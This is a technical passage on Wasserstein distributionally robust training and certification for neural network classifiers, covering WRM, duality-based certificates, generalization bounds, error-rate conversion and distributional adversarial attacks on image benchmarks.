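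The lemma concerns perturbations confined to a box, while WRM uses a penalty instead. The lemma also relies on specially constructed weights, so it does not rule out finding the worst attack on a particular trained network. Smooth activations help only if γ is large enough, because below the threshold even a smooth loss can have many local maxima.

One can check concavity by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input, at each training point. The squared-distance penalty lowers every eigenvalue by 2γ, so the penalized loss is strongly concave near a point if the largest eigenvalue there is below 2γ. Sinha and colleagues describe this check as approximate. It can be badly wrong, because concavity has to hold at every input the attack might reach.

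Take the loss log(1 + e^(−4x)), the data point x = 2 and γ = 0.4. The second derivative at x = 2 is about 0.005, far below 2γ = 0.8, so the point passes the curvature check. Gradient ascent hardly moves and returns a penalized loss of about 0.0003. But the penalized loss is largest at x = −3, where the loss is 12 and the transport penalty is 0.4 × 25 = 10, so the true surrogate is 2. Confidently classified examples are especially prone to this error because the loss is almost flat around them and curves mainly near the decision boundary.

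A stricter check is to bound the curvature at every input. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (2020) derives such bounds from the weights alone, for deep networks with activations such as sigmoid, tanh and softplus. These bounds limit the curvature of the network's outputs, so a bound for the cross-entropy loss must also account for the size of the output gradients.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) works layer by layer and improves one part of the calculation, the bound on how fast each layer's output can change. For the layer x − φ(x), where the slope of φ lies between 0 and 1, bounding the two terms separately and adding the results gives 2, while the improved formula gives the exact value, 1.

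Bounds for whole networks can still be too loose to use. According to *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, upper bounds on the first-order rate of change reach about a million for AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and bounding the curvature is generally at least as hard. If L were a million, a γ above the threshold would keep each move below a millionth of the largest gradient length, and training would hardly differ from ERM.

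### Choosing the penalty and the cost

On MNIST, Sinha and colleagues set γ to about 0.37, which is 0.04 times the average Euclidean length of an image (9.21). The penalized loss was then strongly concave for 98% of the training points. When γ was half as large, strong concavity failed for more than 10% of them. Lowering γ also brought diminishing gains in robustness, as expected if the ascent finds the best attack less often.

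Squared Euclidean distance suits the method because it adds the same curvature in every direction. Many image attacks instead limit the largest change to any pixel. Using the square of that change as the cost breaks the guarantee, because altering any pixel other than the most-changed one adds nothing to the cost, and the penalty therefore adds no curvature in that direction. Sinha and colleagues offer only a heuristic for this case.

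The usual way to keep labels fixed is to assign an infinite transport cost to changing them. Assigning the same cost to changing any pixel outside a small region limits the adversary to something like a sticker placed on the scene.

### The experiments of 2018

The first test used points in the plane drawn from a standard normal distribution and labeled by whether they lie inside or outside a circle of radius √2. Sinha and colleagues removed the points near the circle to leave a wide margin, then trained networks with hidden layers of 4 and 2 units. They set γ = 2, which made the inner problem strongly concave over the training data for the ELU version.

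About 70% of the remaining points belonged to the inner class, so the most efficient way to raise the average loss was to push inner points outward. WRM therefore placed the decision boundary farther out than ERM or training on one-step gradient attacks did. The boundary was evenly rounded with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs. This illustrates the theory well, but it is a visual comparison on a very small problem.

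On MNIST, they compared WRM with ERM and three kinds of adversarial training, using a convolutional network with ELU activations. These three kinds used Euclidean attacks whose radius matched WRM's achieved robustness. All five models classified at least 99% of clean test images correctly. Under projected gradient attacks, every adversarially trained model made fewer errors than the ERM model, and WRM made the fewest. Penalized attacks also moved images less on the WRM model than on the others, which indicates smaller loss gradients around the data.

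WRM's advantage disappeared under large attacks. After training with half the original penalty, the methods performed more similarly. Compared with methods trained with a large limit on the change to any pixel, WRM did better under imperceptible attacks and worse under strong ones, especially when the attacks used that same pixel limit. Sinha and colleagues conclude that WRM, like the other methods, is a heuristic for large budgets.

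They also adapted the method to Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action in each state. The task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 400 steps. After each simulated step, an adversary shifted the next state toward lower reward, subject to a penalty of γ times the transport cost. They then changed the physics, doubling or halving the pole's mass and length and multiplying or dividing gravity by five. The table gives the average number of steps over 1,000 trials.

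| Environment | Ordinary agent | Robust agent |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 399.7 | 400.0 |
| Heavy pole | 150.1 | 334.0 |
| Short pole | 245.2 | 400.0 |
| Strong gravity | 189.8 | 398.5 |

Both agents lasted all 400 steps in the three easier environments. The gains in the other environments are large, and neither agent had trained on the changed physics. However, the experiment compared the robust agent only with one trained without an adversary, so it cannot separate the effect of Wasserstein robustness from the effect of disturbing the state in some other way.

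### Larger networks and a learned penalty

WRM did less well on the benchmarks that became standard. Bui, Le and colleagues (2022) compared it with the method of Mądry and colleagues, here called PGD training, in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*. Their attacks included AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that provides a more reliable test of robustness than projected gradient descent alone.

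| Data | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | WRM | 91.8% | 4.5% |
| MNIST | PGD | 99.4% | 88.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRM | 83.7% | 39.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 86.4% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRM | 56.6% | 21.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 72.4% | 39.3% |

The MNIST comparison is far outside the range for which WRM has guarantees. The attack could change each of the 784 pixels by 0.3, for a total Euclidean distance of up to 8.4, which is almost the norm of an average image. Bui and colleagues obtained results similar to the original ones with the original small network, but WRM was much less effective on larger networks. On CIFAR-10, lowering γ from 0.5 to 0.1 raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 45.2%, higher than with PGD training, but reduced clean accuracy to 71.6%.

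Bui and colleagues' framework extends Wasserstein robustness to TRADES and MART, two popular methods related to PGD training. TRADES penalizes the difference between a model's predictions on the clean and the attacked input, and MART gives this difference more weight when the model assigns the true label a low probability. Both losses need the clean input as well as the attacked one, so the framework represents each example as a triple (x, x, y). The adversary can move the first copy of x at the usual cost, but moving the second copy or the label has infinite cost.

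PGD training, TRADES and a slightly modified MART are provably special cases of Wasserstein distributional robustness in which the cost of moving an input becomes infinite beyond a distance ε. Every permitted move then has a cost of at most ε, so limiting the average cost to ε doesn't restrict the adversary any further. The best penalty is therefore zero, and the adversary moves each input to the worst point within distance ε.

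Training replaces the infinite cost with one that rises steeply beyond ε, and γ is learned along with the model. γ rises when the average transport cost of the attacks in a batch exceeds ε and falls when it is below ε, which resembles solving the constrained problem. In practice, the average cost generally stayed below ε, so γ drifted to zero. At that point the objective no longer penalizes transport, and only the number and size of the ascent steps limit the attack.

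The method still improved accuracy. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a medium-sized image network, accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 42.5% to 44.8% for PGD training, from 49.1% to 49.9% for TRADES and from 48.2% to 49.1% for MART. Bui and colleagues ran this attack on 1,000 images, so the last two gains correspond to eight and nine images. On a larger network and the full test set of 10,000 images, accuracy rose by 0.86 percentage points for PGD training and 0.63 for TRADES.

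The new method improved by 3.08 points on average over six attack sizes. Its learned attacks went slightly beyond ε, but PGD training with its radius enlarged to match improved by only 0.75 points, so the larger radius does not seem to explain most of the gain.

Researchers have also continued to work with fixed or model-dependent penalties. *Wasserstein Robust Performative Prediction via Lagrangian Relaxation* (2026) applies the same robust surrogate to settings where deploying a model changes the data it later receives.

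### Attacks as optimal transport maps

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* addresses the case that WRM's theory doesn't cover, where γ is small enough for a strong adversary and the penalized loss has many peaks. Running gradient ascent separately from each point can then use more transport than necessary. In one of the paper's examples, two points climb to different peaks at a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping their destinations would reduce the total to 28.0 without changing the attacked distribution.

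An optimal attack is cyclically monotone, meaning that no exchange of destinations among two or more points can lower its transport cost. The Monge gap is the excess transport cost of a map that lacks this property, and such an attack falls short of the true worst case by at least γ times this gap.

One remedy, multi-start particle ascent (MPA), attacks a batch of examples together. After several ascent steps, MPA computes each example's penalized loss at every attacked point in the batch and continues that example's ascent from the point where the loss is highest. If the data distribution has positive density everywhere, MPA approaches the global optimum with high probability as the batch grows, for any positive γ. The theorem gives no evidence that a batch of 256 images is large enough in 3,072 dimensions.

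The other remedy trains a second network to produce the attacks. An unconstrained network, such as the transport map in *Worst-case generation via minimax optimization in Wasserstein space* (2025), typically violates cyclical monotonicity. The new method instead uses an input-convex neural network (ICNN), whose output is a convex function of its input, and moves each example to the gradient of that function at that example. The resulting map is always cyclically monotone, which removes wasted transport, but it can still miss the worst case.

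In the CIFAR-10 test, a ResNet-18 already trained on clean images was trained for 50 more epochs (passes through the data) with each robust method. AutoAttack could move each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5. CIFAR-10.1 is a newly collected test set, and the corruptions include noise, blur and simulated weather.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | CIFAR-10.1 | Corruptions | Seconds per epoch |
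|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 93.12% | 0.20% | 87.12% | 81.92% | not given |
| WRM-style ascent | 90.08% | 48.86% | 80.27% | 79.20% | 1,320 |
| PGD | 90.05% | 50.26% | 80.28% | 79.89% | 659 |
| MPA | 91.39% | 54.47% | 82.23% | 83.23% | 3,612 |
| ICNN | 91.41% | 57.71% | 82.56% | 82.77% | 4,037 |

The ICNN method scores almost nine points higher than WRM-style ascent under AutoAttack. It also does better on clean images, but takes three times as long to train. On CIFAR-10.1, however, ERM beats every robust method by more than four points. On corrupted images, MPA and the ICNN method score about one point above ERM.

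The control test again used a pole on a cart, now with a limit of 1,000 steps. The adversary changed the pole's mass and length instead of the state. At a penalty of 1, the average numbers of steps were as follows:

| Environment | ERM | WRM-style ascent | MPA | ICNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 186.4 | 342.4 | 570.3 | 829.3 |
| Heavy pole | 178.6 | 278.8 | 426.3 | 725.2 |
| Short pole | 155.6 | 236.4 | 342.3 | 561.7 |
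| Strong gravity | 157.6 | 238.4 | 339.8 | 472.5 |

The ICNN method also came first at penalties of 0.1 and 0.5. But the ERM controller lasted only 186 steps in the original environment, where it faced no shift. Much of the difference may therefore come from faster or better learning. Sinha and colleagues had also noticed that their robust agent learned the unmodified task faster than the ordinary one.

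## Computing the certificate and reading it correctly

Computing the certificate for a trained model takes little more than attacking each data point with a penalty γ, averaging the resulting surrogate losses and adding γρ. Bounding the loss on unseen data requires one more term.

### The three terms of the bound

Sinha and colleagues assume that the loss never exceeds M in size, at any data point and for any parameters that training could produce. They prove (Theorem 3 in their paper) that with probability at least 1 − e^(−t) over the draw of n training examples,

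worst-case loss over the ball around P₀ ≤ γρ + (1/n) Σ φ_γ(θ; zᵢ) + εₙ(t)

The first term accounts for the budget, and the second is the average surrogate on the sample. The third, εₙ(t), is a statistical error term that allows for the sample average being lower than the average under P₀.

The ball on the left-hand side is centered on the unknown true distribution P₀. The proof applies the duality bound to P₀, which gives γρ + E[φ_γ(Z₀)], and then replaces the expectation with the sample mean. This step only requires the sample mean to be close to the expectation; the sample need not be close to P₀ in Wasserstein distance, so the bound avoids the slow N^(−1/d) rate.

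The bound holds for all θ, ρ and γ simultaneously, so it applies to any model that training produces, even if training stopped far from the optimum, and to budgets chosen afterwards.

### Where the bound is tight

Let ẑᵢ be the point to which the penalized attack moves zᵢ. The achieved robustness is the average transport cost of these moves:

ρ̂ = (1/n) Σ c(ẑᵢ, zᵢ)

The average surrogate equals the average loss at the attacked points minus γρ̂, so at the budget ρ = ρ̂ the first two terms of the certificate add up to that average loss. An adversary with this budget can cause that loss, because the attacked points form a distribution inside the ball around the sample. Apart from the statistical error, no smaller upper bound is possible at this budget.

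For a fixed γ, the certificate is a straight line in ρ that touches the concave worst-case curve only at ρ̂, so it is loose at other budgets. For example, with a linear loss that has an average of 0.30 and a slope of 2, and with γ = 10, the attack moves every point by 0.1. This gives ρ̂ = 0.01 and an average surrogate of 0.30 + 2²/40 = 0.40. The certificate is then 0.40 + 10ρ, and the exact worst case is 0.30 + 2√ρ.

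| Budget ρ | Certificate at γ = 10 | Exact worst case | Penalty that gives the exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.425 | 0.40 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 |
| 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 5 |

In this example the excess is γ(√ρ − √ρ̂)², so it grows with the square of the difference between the two radii.

Certifying a different budget requires computing new surrogates at a different γ, but no retraining. The derivative of γρ + E[φ_γ] with respect to γ is ρ − ρ̂, so the bound is lowest at the γ where the achieved robustness ρ̂ equals the budget ρ. If the attack uses more than ρ on average, γ should go up, and if it uses less, γ should go down. If lowering γ would take it below the concavity threshold, staying above the threshold and accepting a looser bound is safer.

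### The published plots

Sinha and colleagues plotted the first two terms of the certificate against the budget for their synthetic circle data and for MNIST. For comparison, they attacked the test set at a series of penalties and plotted the average loss each attack caused against its average transport cost. The certificate held at every budget plotted, and on the synthetic data it was almost tight near the achieved robustness.

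The plots leave out εₙ(t), so the line shows only the computable part of the proven bound. The comparison curve comes from gradient ascent and may lie below the true worst case when the penalty is small. This matters more in another MNIST plot, made with half the training penalty. The plots are good evidence that the surrogate on the training data predicts the surrogate on test data for two small problems, but they do not confirm the guarantee itself.

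### The statistical error term

One part of εₙ(t) is proportional to M√(t/n) and pays for confidence. A confidence level of 95% corresponds to t ≈ 3.

The other part is needed because training chose θ using the same data. It depends on covering numbers, which measure how rich a class of models is. The covering number at scale ε is the smallest number of loss functions such that every loss function in the class is within ε of one of them at every possible data point. The error term adds up the square root of the logarithm of this number over all scales and divides by √n. (The printed formula also multiplies by γ. The paper's own corollary drops this factor, and for a given γ it seems unnecessary, since the surrogates of two models never differ by more than their losses do.)

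If the loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change, this part is of order √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. For a network with a million parameters and the 60,000 training images of MNIST, √(d/n) is about 4.1 before constants, while guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a cross-entropy loss of only 2.3. Reducing √(d/n) to 0.1 would take 100 examples per parameter.

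Sinha and colleagues warn that their bounds "may be too large" to be practical in security-critical applications. They add that most learning-theoretic guarantees for deep networks have the same problem, and suggest replacing covering numbers with finer measures of complexity.

They also prove (Theorem 4) that the robustness achieved on the training set is within about √(d/n) of its value under P₀. This result requires bounded inputs and a γ above the concavity threshold. Above the threshold, a small change in the parameters moves each attacked point only slightly, but the guarantee weakens as γ approaches the threshold. With enough data, the achieved robustness is therefore positive unless the input gradient of the loss is zero almost everywhere.

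### A certificate from held-out data

Sinha and colleagues also apply duality to a test set, which gives a bound without any statistical error:

worst-case loss over the ball around the test set ≤ γρ + average surrogate on the test set

The certificate holds for a network of any size, but it covers only altered versions of the test examples used to compute it. It gives no guarantee for other examples from the same source, even without a distribution shift.

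A guarantee for the population is still possible if nobody used the test set to choose θ or γ. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and M. The surrogates of the test points are then independent draws of a single random variable between 0 and M, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of a sample mean, gives

worst-case loss over the ball around P₀ ≤ γρ + average test surrogate + M√(t/(2n))

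with probability at least 1 − e^(−t), where n is now the size of the test set. The number of parameters has disappeared because only one model is involved. With M = 1, 10,000 test examples and 95% confidence, the last term is 0.012. Picking the best of 20 penalties on the same test set means replacing t with t + ln 20, which raises the term to 0.017.

Cross-entropy has no upper limit, but capping each surrogate at M certifies the loss capped at M. The independence assumption needs more care in perception, because 10,000 consecutive video frames carry much less information than 10,000 separate scenes.

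### Newer statistical theory

Other researchers look for a ball around the sample whose worst-case loss exceeds the true loss without an added error term. They originally made the ball large enough to contain P₀. The survey *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) notes that a radius shrinking at the rate N^(−1/d) is essentially the best possible for containing P₀, but that the guarantee does not require the ball to contain it.

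*Finite-Sample Guarantees for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Gao, 2020) showed that a radius of order 1/√n is enough for the worst-case loss to bound the true average loss, up to a remainder of order 1/n. For a linear loss with slope 2 and inputs from a standard normal distribution in any dimension, the true average loss exceeds the sample average by at most 2√(6/n) with 95% confidence, which is 0.049 for 10,000 examples. A ball of radius 0.0245 raises the worst-case loss above the sample average by the same amount, although in 3,072 dimensions P₀ lies far outside that ball. For a whole family of models, the radius generally grows to about √(d/n), and finer arguments remove the dependence on d only in some cases. Gao's result also covers only unshifted data, so a ball of this size makes no allowance for a change in distribution.

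*Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models* (Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, 2023) removed the remainder and allowed for shifts. With high probability, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius r around the sample is at least the loss under every distribution whose squared distance from P₀ is at most r(r − rₙ), where rₙ is of order 1/√n. If r = 0.2 and rₙ = 0.05, this product is 0.03, which leaves a radius of about 0.17 for real shifts. The radius r must also stay below a critical value, beyond which the adversary can move all the data to the inputs where some model has its highest loss, and the worst case for that model no longer depends on the data.

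*Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models* (Le and Malick, 2024) extends the exact guarantee to losses with kinks, including those of ReLU networks, and gives explicit constants, which are very large. The budget must exceed α/√n, where α is at least 48 times the highest loss times a complexity measure proportional to √d. If the highest loss is 1 and the complexity measure is 1,000 for a million parameters, 60,000 images require a budget of at least 196. Turning an average MNIST image completely black takes a budget of only about 9.21² ≈ 85.

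Adversarial training often uses costs that these results do not cover, such as one that is zero up to a distance δ and then rises. Birrell and Shen (2026), in *Statistical Guarantees for Distributionally Robust Optimization with Optimal Transport and OT-Regularized Divergences*, cover both these soft limits and the hard limit of pointwise attacks. If the loss lies between 0 and β, the lowest worst-case loss that any model reaches on the population exceeds the corresponding value on the sample by at least 2Dₙ + ε with probability at most exp(−2ε²n/β²). Dₙ is again a covering-number term that shrinks as 1/√n. It accounts for the choice of both θ and γ, and with squared distance, choosing γ adds about as much complexity as two extra parameters. The bound does not depend on the budget, while an earlier bound for fixed budgets grew as the budget approached zero.

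Birrell and Shen also compare the trained model's worst-case loss on the population with that of the best model in the class. The gap includes an explicit term, unknown for deep networks, for how far the trained model's robust loss on the sample is above the minimum.

Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, describe the distribution of the sampling error rather than bounding it. They study the lowest risk that any classifier can achieve against a penalized adversary. When computed on n examples, this risk is approximately normally distributed around its mean, with a spread of order 1/√n. That mean may differ from the population value, so the estimate can be biased. Adding random noise to the inputs removes this problem, but the result then applies to the noisy population.

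Their theorems exclude the hard distance limit, and an example with three classes shows why. The classes sit at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the adversary can move each point by up to a total of 1 along the two axes. All three can reach the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, so the lowest possible risk is 2/3. If the third class moves even slightly left, it can no longer meet the others and the risk drops to 1/3. A tiny sampling error could therefore change the risk greatly.

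All five results assume independent samples. Their other main assumptions differ:

| Result | Data | Loss and models | Transport cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao | Wasserstein distance from P₀ at most √(τ × Kullback–Leibler divergence) for some constant τ; true of all bounded data at order 1, stricter at order 2 | Bounded slope (order 1) or smooth gradient (order 2) | A norm to the power p, from 1 to 2 |
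| Azizian and colleagues | Bounded convex set, with the data away from its edge | Twice differentiable, with gradients that do not vanish on average | Half the squared Euclidean distance |
| Le and Malick | Compact set | Continuous; no model already at its highest loss on all the data | Continuous and finite, so changing a label has a finite price |
| Birrell and Shen | Convex set of inputs | Bounded loss with a bounded slope in the input; finite covering numbers | Bounded wherever it is finite; label changes may cost infinity |
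| Kim and Kwon | A unique solution to the dual problem, proved for two classes under further conditions | All measurable classifiers; loss is 1 minus the probability given to the true class | Strictly convex, growing faster than distance |

The central limit theorem gives an error bar for a particular network when applied to surrogate values computed on held-out examples. If these values have a standard deviation of 0.5 over 10,000 examples, an approximate 95% upper limit on the expected surrogate is their mean plus 0.008. Kim and Kwon's theorems do not provide such an error bar, because Kim and Kwon optimize over all classifiers.

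### How a certificate goes wrong

The most serious errors occur in the inner maximization. In the linear example, suppose the attack stops after moving each point by 0.05 instead of 0.1. The computed surrogate is then 0.375 instead of 0.40, and the reported certificate at ρ = 0.01 is 0.475. The true worst case is 0.50, so the certificate is not an upper bound.

If the penalized loss is strongly concave with strength m, the surrogate exceeds the computed value by at most ‖g‖²/(2m), where g is the gradient of the penalized loss at the stopping point. Adding this amount to the computed value corrects the error. Here m = 20 and ‖g‖ = 1, so the correction is 0.025, which restores the bound of 0.50.

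When γ is below the concavity threshold, no such correction is available. The gradient can be almost zero at a minor peak while a much higher peak lies elsewhere, as in the earlier example of a confidently classified point. For a capped loss, one safe option is to assign the cap M to every point whose maximum is in doubt. With M = 5, this adds at most 0.1 to the certificate if 2% of the points are in doubt, and up to 0.5 if 10% are.

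Other mistakes come from misreading a correct number. Reading a squared-distance budget of 0.04 as a distance understates the guarantee, which covers a distance of 0.2. For budgets above 1, the same mistake is more dangerous because it overstates the guarantee. A budget of 4, for example, covers a distance of only 2. Conventions also differ between papers. Azizian and colleagues put a factor of ½ in the cost, so their radius r is a Euclidean radius of √2·r.

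Finally, a certified loss of 0.50 is an average, so it allows a loss of 5 on one input in ten if the loss on the others is zero.

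## Testing the certificate and converting loss into error rates

A certified cross-entropy of 0.50 is hard to use, because people who rely on a classifier want to know how often it will be wrong. Duality gives the exact worst-case error rate if one knows how far each input is from being misclassified. These distances are hard to compute for neural networks, so in practice one bounds the worst-case error rate from above with a certificate and from below with attacks.

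### The worst-case probability of an error

Let A be the set of bad outcomes. For a classifier, A contains every input-label pair for which the true class does not score strictly higher than every other class. The same calculation works for other events, such as a perception output that violates a contract. Let the loss be the indicator of A, which is 1 on A and 0 elsewhere, and let d(z₀) be the lowest transport cost from z₀ to A.

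With a penalty γ, the adversary has two sensible options at a correctly classified point. Staying put earns 0, and moving to the nearest error earns 1 − γd(z₀). The robust surrogate is the larger of the two, so the duality formula becomes

worst-case probability of A = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γρ + E[max(0, 1 − γd(Z₀))] }

Blanchet and Murthy derive this formula for any closed set A. Counting ties as errors makes A closed when the network's scores are continuous.

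*Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity* (Ho-Nguyen and Wright, 2020) shows that on a finite sample this is a fractional knapsack problem. Turning one unit of probability into errors uses d units of the adversary's budget, so the best strategy is to move the mass with the smallest d first until the budget runs out.

Suppose the cost equals the distance and the budget is 0.1:

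| Share of images | Distance to nearest error | Cost of moving the whole share | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0 | already wrong |
| 4% | 1 | 0.04 | 4% |
| 15% | 2 | 0.30 | 3% |
| 80% | 10 | 8.00 | 0% |

Moving the 4% uses 0.04 of the 0.1 transport budget. The remaining 0.06 is enough to move another 3% a distance of 2, so the error rate rises from 1% to 8%. At γ = 1/2, the dual formula also gives 0.05 + 0.01 + 0.04 × ½ = 0.08. Every γ gives an upper bound and this allocation attains 8%, so 8% is the exact worst case. A pointwise adversary of radius 0.1 leaves the error rate at 1%, because no correctly classified image lies within 0.1 of an error.

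The adversary moves no point farther than 1/γ, which is 2 here. It may have to split the mass of a point only if that point is exactly 1/γ from an error. If the distances vary continuously, no split is necessary, and Blanchet and Murthy show that the worst-case error rate is the share of the original data within 1/γ of an error. A distributional adversary with a small average budget can therefore cause as many errors as a pointwise adversary with a much larger radius.

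If the cost is squared distance, the transport costs in the example become 0, 1, 4 and 100. A budget of 0.1 is then enough to move the 4% and another 1.5%, which gives an error rate of 6.5%.

The same allocation also gives the largest budget that keeps the error rate at or below a tolerated level τ. Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the worst-case error rate is at most τ exactly when moving the most easily misclassified share τ of the data into error requires a budget of at least ρ. For a tolerance of 20%, the budget in the example can be as large as 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34. The paper expresses this condition using the conditional value-at-risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst share of outcomes. Here it averages the distances of the images closest to an error, so the answer would be the same if the 80% of images at distance 10 were at distance 1,000.

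Error rates can rise steeply at small budgets. If correctly classified images have a density h near the boundary, the adversary can move all those within a distance t across it, which uses ht²/2 of the budget and raises the error rate by ht. Using a full budget of ρ therefore raises the error rate by √(2hρ). With h = 0.5, a budget of 0.0001 adds one percentage point, and a hundredth of that budget still adds a tenth of a point. A loss whose slope is at most 1 would rise by no more than 0.0001 at the larger budget.

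For a linear classifier, the distance to an error is the true class's margin divided by the length of the weight vector, so the formula can serve as a training objective. This objective is a penalty on the weights plus a ramp loss, which is 1 on errors and falls to 0 as the margin grows. It is not convex, but in Ho-Nguyen and Wright's experiments, standard descent methods appeared to reach its global minimum. They also prove that when the budget is small enough, the best classifier has the largest margin among those that make the fewest errors on the sample. Pointwise training with a small radius may not find this classifier, because on separable data every classifier with a margin above that radius does equally well.

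### Cross-entropy can rank models wrongly

Neural networks have no such formula for the distance, and gradient ascent cannot maximize the indicator loss because its gradient is zero almost everywhere. Certificates therefore use a smooth loss, usually cross-entropy. The model with the lower certified loss does not always have the lower worst-case error rate, even if both worst cases are computed exactly.

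Le and colleagues asked which losses always rank models in the same order as their worst-case error rates. They keep labels fixed and require agreement for every finite data set, every positive radius and every pair of models. A model can be any measurable function from inputs to class scores. They prove that, at any Wasserstein order from 1 to infinity, the only losses that qualify have the form

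loss = b_y + a × (1 if the prediction is wrong, 0 if it is right), with a > 0

The offset b_y may depend on the label y but not on the prediction, so all correct predictions of a given label must have the same loss. This rules out cross-entropy, which is lower when a correct prediction is more confident.

The proof builds a counterexample for any loss that gives different values to two correct predictions. Suppose model A gives the true class a probability of 0.99 on 90% of the data and narrowly misclassifies the other 10%, with a true-class probability of 0.49. Its average cross-entropy is about 0.08. Model B is right on all the data but gives the true class a probability of only 0.6, so its cross-entropy is 0.51. A has the lower loss even though it makes all the errors. Similar constructions show that all errors must have the same loss too, and that the difference in loss between a wrong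 and a right prediction must be the same for every label.

To extend the argument to a positive radius, Le and colleagues place the data points far apart and make each model's scores constant in a large region around each point. The adversary can then change the scores on only a small fraction of the probability mass, so the ranking without an attack still holds under attack.

Their second theorem shows that the disagreement can be almost total. It applies if the lowest loss on an error is higher than the lowest loss on a correct prediction, but no higher than the highest loss on a correct prediction. Cross-entropy with K classes satisfies this condition because its values on correct predictions range from near 0 to near log K, while its values on errors start at log 2 ≈ 0.69.

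For ten classes and a finite Wasserstein order, the construction puts all the data at a single input. The first model is confidently right everywhere except at one other input, where it is narrowly wrong. That input is just close enough for the adversary to move 99% of the mass there. The second model gives all ten classes nearly equal scores everywhere but always puts the true class slightly ahead. The first model has a worst-case error rate of 99% and a worst-case cross-entropy of about 0.69, while the second has 0% and about 2.30. Choosing the model with the lower worst-case cross-entropy therefore selects the one with the 99% worst-case error rate.

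These models are artificial, but worst-case loss and worst-case error can also rank trained networks differently. Le and colleagues compared a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with eight other networks, using attacks to estimate both. On the full test set, one of the eight had higher worst-case accuracy than the ResNet-18 but also higher worst-case cross-entropy, at orders 1, 2 and infinity.

For each pair, they also found an unaltered test image that the model with the lower cross-entropy misclassifies. The other model correctly classifies that image and every attacked version in its candidate set. If that image is the entire data set, the estimated worst-case error rate is 100% for the first model and 0% for the second. Because the researchers selected the images to produce this reversal, the examples show that such reversals exist in trained networks, but not that they are common.

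### What a certified loss still guarantees

A certified loss gives an upper bound on the error rate if the loss is never negative and is at least 1 on every error. Such a loss is at least as large as the error indicator at every point, so its average is at least the error rate under every distribution in the ball, including the worst one.

Cross-entropy divided by log 2 is an upper bound on the zero-one loss. When a classifier is wrong, some other class has at least the true class's probability, so the true class has probability at most ½ and the cross-entropy is at least log 2. A certified cross-entropy of 0.10 therefore guarantees an error rate of at most 0.10/0.693 ≈ 14.4%. A certified value of 0.50 guarantees only that the error rate is at most about 72%, and values above 0.693 give no guarantee because the bound exceeds 100%.

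Much of the slack comes from confident mistakes. A single error with a loss of 10 counts as 14 errors in this bound. The remedy is to cap each surrogate at log 2 before averaging, because the capped loss is still at least log 2 on every error. The held-out certificate then becomes

worst-case error rate ≤ (γρ + average capped surrogate)/log 2 + √(t/(2n))

The last term is the same Hoeffding correction as before.

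Capping does not help with low-confidence correct predictions. If the classifier gives the true class of an unattacked image a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51 and the image counts as at least 0.74 of an error, even though the prediction is correct. In the artificial ten-class example, the bound is nearly exact for the model that is wrong 99% of the time but useless for the model that is never wrong. A high bound is therefore not evidence against a model, although a low one is good evidence for it.

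### Attacks on the whole distribution

An attack tests the certificate's upper bound by giving a lower bound on the worst-case error rate. Any altered data set that stays within the budget is a distribution in the ball, so the error rate on it can't exceed the worst case.

The attack by Bai and colleagues uses the gradient-norm expansion to set how far each image moves. If the perturbations exceed the budget, the attack shrinks them all by a common factor. It measures the budget used by pairing each image with its altered version. Another pairing may give a smaller distance, so this method can overstate the Wasserstein distance but not understate it. The attacked data therefore stay inside the Wasserstein ball.

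The attack needs a loss that gives no weight to images the model already misclassifies. Bai and colleagues obtain one by setting the difference of logits ratio (DLR), a standard attack loss, to zero on those images. DLR takes the difference between the true class's score and the highest competing score, then divides it by the gap between the largest and third-largest scores. With the largest pixel change as the distance and an order-2 radius of 8/255, the rectified loss gave the 45.46% average accuracy reported earlier, while cross-entropy gave 61.32% and ordinary DLR gave 79.00%. A tester who used ordinary DLR would have overstated accuracy by at least 33 percentage points.

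Distributional attacks can also reveal differences between models that perform similarly under pointwise attacks. Among the CIFAR-10 networks, one by Gowal and co-authors kept 66.11% accuracy under pointwise attacks of size 8/255, and one by Rebuffi and co-authors kept 66.58%. Under the order-2 distributional attack of the same radius, their accuracies were 59.34% and 47.97%, respectively.

Still, gradients are poor at identifying the budget allocation that causes the most errors. The knapsack solution leaves images unchanged if they are too far from an error, and moves the others only as far as the decision boundary. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025), which studies neural networks that trade to offset financial risk, treats each sample's share of the budget as a variable. In its attack, each perturbation is a size times a direction, and repeated gradient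 steps improve both.

### Finding nearby errors and then allocating mass

Le and colleagues follow the knapsack solution more directly, with an attack in two stages. In the first stage, they look for a misclassified input near each correctly classified image:

1. Pick the few wrong classes with the highest scores.
2. For each of these classes, take up to 16 steps in the direction that raises its score most relative to the true class.
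3. When the prediction becomes wrong, halve the interval between the last correct input and the first wrong one eight times to get close to the boundary.
4. Keep the nearest error found.

In the second stage, a linear program computes how much of each image's probability to move to its candidate errors to maximize the error rate within the transport budget. With one candidate per image, this is the earlier knapsack problem with the distances found by the search in place of the true ones, so at most one image's mass has to be split.

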